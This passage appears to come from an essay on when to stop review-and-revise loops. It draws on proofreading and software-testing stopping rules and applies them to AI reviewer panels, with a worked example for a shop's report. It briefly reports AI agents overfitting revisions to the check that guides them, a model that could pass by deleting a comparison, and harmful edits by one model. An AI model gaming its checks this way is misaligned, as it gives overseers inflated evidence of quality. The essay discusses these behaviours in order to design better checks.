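Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky (1982) studied a simpler version of the problem, which *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* sets out. A manuscript has an unknown number of misprints. The number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events, with a known average λ. Each reading finds each remaining misprint with probability p, and somebody corrects it. A reading costs c1, and a misprint that remains at the end costs c2. After n readings, the next one will find λp(1 − p)ⁿ misprints on average, so the best rule is to stop as soon as

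λp(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c1/c2.

Suppose the shop's annual report has 10 wrong numbers on average, each reading finds 60 percent of those remaining, a reading costs $5, and each wrong number left in costs $100. A sixth reading should find 0.061 wrong numbers and save about $6, so the shop pays for it. A seventh should find 0.025 and save about $2.50, so the shop stops after six.

This rule doesn't depend on what the readings find, so the shop could decide on six readings before anyone opened the report. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) shows that this follows from the Poisson assumption, under which the number of errors found is independent of the number left. The table applies Ferguson's formulas to a report with 10 errors on average, after one reading that finds 60 percent of errors on average.

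| Errors in such reports | Left if the reading found 2 | Left if it found 6 | Left if it found 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Poisson | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| More variable than Poisson | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

AI drafts probably belong in the last row, because some are much worse than others. If so, a reading that finds many errors is a reason to expect more errors and do another round.

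Ferguson and Hardwick, in *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1989), let the detection probability and the cost of a missed misprint change from one reading to the next. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the best number of readings can still be set in advance. *Right or Wrong?* (2016), a statistician's blog post, applies their method to the numbers in a statistical report. In its example, 37 errors are expected to remain after a first day of checking. Each further round takes a working day, and the detection rate falls from 80 percent in the first of these rounds to 33 percent in the fifth. The best plan is five more rounds, which leave about half an error on average. The statistician had not heard of anyone using such methods seriously in software engineering.

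Tierney (1983) objected to the 1982 paper in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, pointing out that misprints are not equally easy to find. "Adn" is easier to spot than a misspelt German title or a wrong cross-reference between equations. In one of Tierney's examples, a reading catches 90 percent of misprints on average, and after four readings 22 times as many remain as the simple model predicts. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a proposal from volunteers who proofread digitised books, adjusts Ferguson and Hardwick's method for the same reason.

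Tierney's correction averages p(1 − p)ⁿ over the different kinds of misprint. It can lead to fewer readings even though more errors remain. Suppose 5 of the 10 wrong numbers each have a 60 percent chance of being caught in a reading and the other 5 have no chance. A shop that assumed a 30 percent chance for all 10 would pay for 12 readings and expect to miss almost nothing. With Tierney's correction, it would stop after 5 readings and know that about 5 errors remained. Another reading by the same reviewer would not find them, so the money should go to a different kind of check.

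### When to release software

Dalal and Mallows (1988) applied the same reasoning to software, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains their rule. Let f be the cost of a day's testing, including the cost of delaying the release, and c the saving from finding a bug before release instead of after it. Suppose testers find a share μ of the remaining bugs each day. If they have found k bugs by day t, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) remain, and testing should stop when

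c × μ × k / (e^(μt) − 1) ≤ f.

The left side is what the next day's finds should save. At that point, about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

The post simulates a program with 1,250 bugs. Testers find about 1.9 percent of the remaining bugs each day. If a day of testing costs five times as much as finding one bug early saves, they should stop on day 82, by which point they have found 989 bugs and the formula correctly estimates that 261 remain. If a day of testing costs only as much as finding one bug early saves, they should continue until about 52 remain. In each case, stopping at that point gives the lowest expected cost, even though the released program still has bugs.

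The saving per bug should include more than the cost of repair. Dalal and Mallows (1990), in *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software*, count customer dissatisfaction among the costs of release. These models add up a separate cost for each bug, but a single mistake about refunds could make the shop's whole report worthless.

AI review loops break several of the models' assumptions. The models assume that every reported error is real and that every correction works and does no damage, so any number of readings can be justified if errors are treated as serious enough. An AI loop has false alarms and failed repairs, and the blog post notes that fixing a bug often creates new ones. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) describes the assumption that code stays frozen during testing as "common and usually unwarranted".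 The models also assume that detection rates are known in advance and that testers find errors independently of each other.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, apply optimal stopping to AI revision. Three models rewrote code for 50 programming tasks, ten times each. A program that failed its tests scored zero, and one that passed scored higher the less time and memory it used. The loop always kept the best version so far, so another round could cost money but could not lower the score. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the expected gain shrank as the score rose. The resulting rule is to stop once the score passes a threshold that depends on the price of a round. Hammar and colleagues report that this rule was considerably more cost-efficient than earlier ones. It requires a score that can be trusted,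 though, and the shop has only its reviewers' flags.

### A rule for the shop

The shop could run its loop like this:

1. Write down what counts as a defect before the first review, including failure to answer whether the email brings customers back.
2. Measure the review process on old reports, some with planted mistakes and some that people have verified.
3. Freeze the current version and run every automatic check on it.
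4. Give it to reviewers of different kinds who have not seen earlier verdicts, and tell them that "nothing to report" is an acceptable answer.
5. Require evidence for every flag. Revise the report if the evidence confirms a defect, drop the flag if the evidence refutes it, and pass the remaining disputes to a person.
6. Save every version, and keep the old one unless the new one does better on a check that did not guide the revision.
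7. Stop when another round would cost more than it is likely to save, or after five rounds. If the limit ended the loop, mark the report as unfinished.

Writing the standard first prevents reviewers from treating matters of taste as defects. It also stops the model from passing by deleting the comparison. Dong's experiment on scientific code partly supports this. Naming the actual task in the instructions nearly halved the share of correct programs that the reviewer flagged.

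### Measuring the review

The shop needs to test its reviewers both on reports with planted defects, to measure how often they miss something, and on reports known to be sound, to measure how often they object when nothing is wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which model judges recognised 96 percent of good answers but less than 25 percent of bad ones. Those judges would have looked excellent if tested only on good answers, even though their approval was weak evidence that an answer was good.

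Rates estimated from small samples are imprecise. If a reviewer flags 12 of 20 reports with planted mistakes, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. Flagging 60 of 100 narrows the range to between 50 and 70 percent. Across the wider range, with the other three rates unchanged, the limit on useful rounds varies only from 90 to 95 percent, but b varies much more. Starting from even odds, three clean reviews leave a 34 percent chance of a defect if the detection rate is 36 percent, and about a 1 percent chance if it is 81 percent.

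The shop also needs to measure the repair and damage rates. It can give the revising model true flags on defective reports and false flags on sound ones, then count the repairs and the new mistakes. Wu and colleagues warn that an error in these estimates can reverse the sign of the expected gain. At b = 80 percent, the expected gain is 4.4 points using the shop's rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.4 and the true damage rate 0.3, the round would instead lose 3.6 points.

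The shop should also measure the miss rate of the reviewer panel as a whole, because multiplying the reviewers' separate miss rates assumes that their misses are independent. If every reviewer misses the same 9 of 50 planted defects, the panel's miss rate is 18 percent, regardless of the individual rates.

Planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, as Musa and colleagues objected. Planting copies of mistakes that people found in old reports after release should help, since a review had already missed them. None of the experiments described so far tested whether catch rates measured this way predict how often reviewers catch new defects.

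### Choosing reviewers and checking flags

Reviewers who see an earlier verdict may adopt it. Agarwal cites experiments by Song in which reviewers with a fresh context outperformed reviewers working in the same session, and additional rounds lowered quality. In Agarwal's own system, the agents that attack a claim at the first stage see only the claim, not the reasoning of the agent that supports it.

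Agarwal used that system for 31 days to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries and the C++ standard. Agents proposed about 171 possible security flaws, and other agents rejected about 79 percent. Ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a separate agent then compiled the library, ran a test and found that the weakness did not exist. This is a strong reason to demand evidence that someone can check, as Qiu and Gill did when they made their critic cite code.

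A model from another company found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from a single model family had approved. This supports using different kinds of reviewers, but the sample is small, and Agarwal did not remove the parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed.

Automatic checks prevent a different error, in which every reviewer misses something a program would always catch. They can also work with models. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a model-based filter sorted real warnings from false ones with 93 to 94 percent accuracy at a company that scans its code with an automatic analyser. The models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. But the filter could not find bugs the analyser had missed.

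Letting reviewers answer "nothing to report" may discourage them from inventing defects. This option was not enough to stop Gemini's harmful edits, and none of these studies tested it alone, but it is easy to include.

Some disputes need a person to settle them. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, another of the libraries, but the flaw turned out to be real and received a public vulnerability number. The system leaves it to a human to revive such candidates. One case can't show how often this intervention helps, and a person who had to settle every dispute would soon become the most expensive part of the loop.

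### Keeping the best version

Keeping earlier versions prevents a late revision from spoiling a report that was already sound. Wu and colleagues used a fallback that keeps the best version so far, and it worked well when the model making repairs had a corrupted copy of the problem. Deciding which version is best is difficult, because repeated revision can improve a report's results on the check that guides it without improving the report.

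Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Tool to Teammate*. Three coding agents repeatedly revised the instructions that a model used to label conversations between students and an AI tutor. After each revision, the agents compared the model's labels with human labels for 80 conversations. Cohen's kappa measured the agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect.

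The agents' best versions scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the conversations used for revision. Chen and colleagues then repeated the work with 60 conversations for revision and 20 held back, rotating the groups. Average scores on the held-back conversations were only 0.72 to 0.78, compared with about 0.70 for the original instructions. So the revisions helped, but much less than the agents' own checks suggested.

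More rounds did not help either. One agent reached 0.93 with its seventh version, and the next three scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91. In another run, an agent shortened the instructions to save money. The program could then read the model's output for only 7 of the 80 conversations, and the score fell from 0.86 to 0.60. The next version recovered most of the loss, but a loop that always returned its latest version could have stopped at 0.60.

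Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the final version using data that was not used in the revisions. They did not test this advice, because they picked their own best versions using the scores that had guided the agents. The shop could follow it by setting aside a hand-checked sample of orders that the revising model never sees and using it only to compare finished versions.

The five-round limit is only a backstop because, as Shrivastava points out, a hard report may need more. None of these studies compared five rounds with other limits for a loop like the shop's, or tested the seven steps together.

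### A halting statement

When the loop stops, the shop should attach a short statement that helps readers judge how much to rely on the review. The following example uses invented figures. Half of the shop's earlier reports still had a defect at this stage, so the starting estimate is 1 in 2. The panel missed 9 of 50 planted defects and raised no flag on 45 of 50 sound reports, so a review without flags multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.2 and lowers the chance of one to 1 in 6.

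The shop also ran the panel a second time on the test reports it had not flagged. The panel caught 1 of the 9 missed defects and raised false alarms on 2 of the 45 sound reports. With a repair rate of 0.5 and a damage rate of 0.1, another round would gain about 0.6 percentage points. If a wrong conclusion costs $2,000, that gain is worth about $11, less than the $40 the round costs. If a wrong conclusion costs $100,000, the gain is worth more than $500, though a different kind of reviewer would probably be a better use of the money.

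> We stopped revising the reminder-email report at version 3, after round 3 of at most 5, because another round would cost more than we expect it to save. We counted as a defect any fault that changes a number or the conclusion, or leaves unanswered whether the email brings customers back. We did not review style. The script runs, the two groups add up to the full customer list, and every number in the report matches the script's output. A separate program confirmed that the totals exclude refunded orders. Two models from different companies read this version separately, without seeing earlier reviews, and neither reported a defect. No person checked the whole report. Together, the same two models and checks flagged 41 of 50 old reports with planted defects (82 percent, plausible range 69 to 91) and 5 of 50 sound ones (10 percent, plausible range 3 to 22). Six of the nine defects they missed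 concerned which customers had received the email. Version 1 counted refunded orders, but the sales manager decided that a refunded order does not count as a customer coming back. Version 2 corrected this but left an old figure in the summary, which version 3 corrects. We estimate a 1 in 6 chance that a defect remains, so we recommend checking the list of who received the reminder before emailing every customer.
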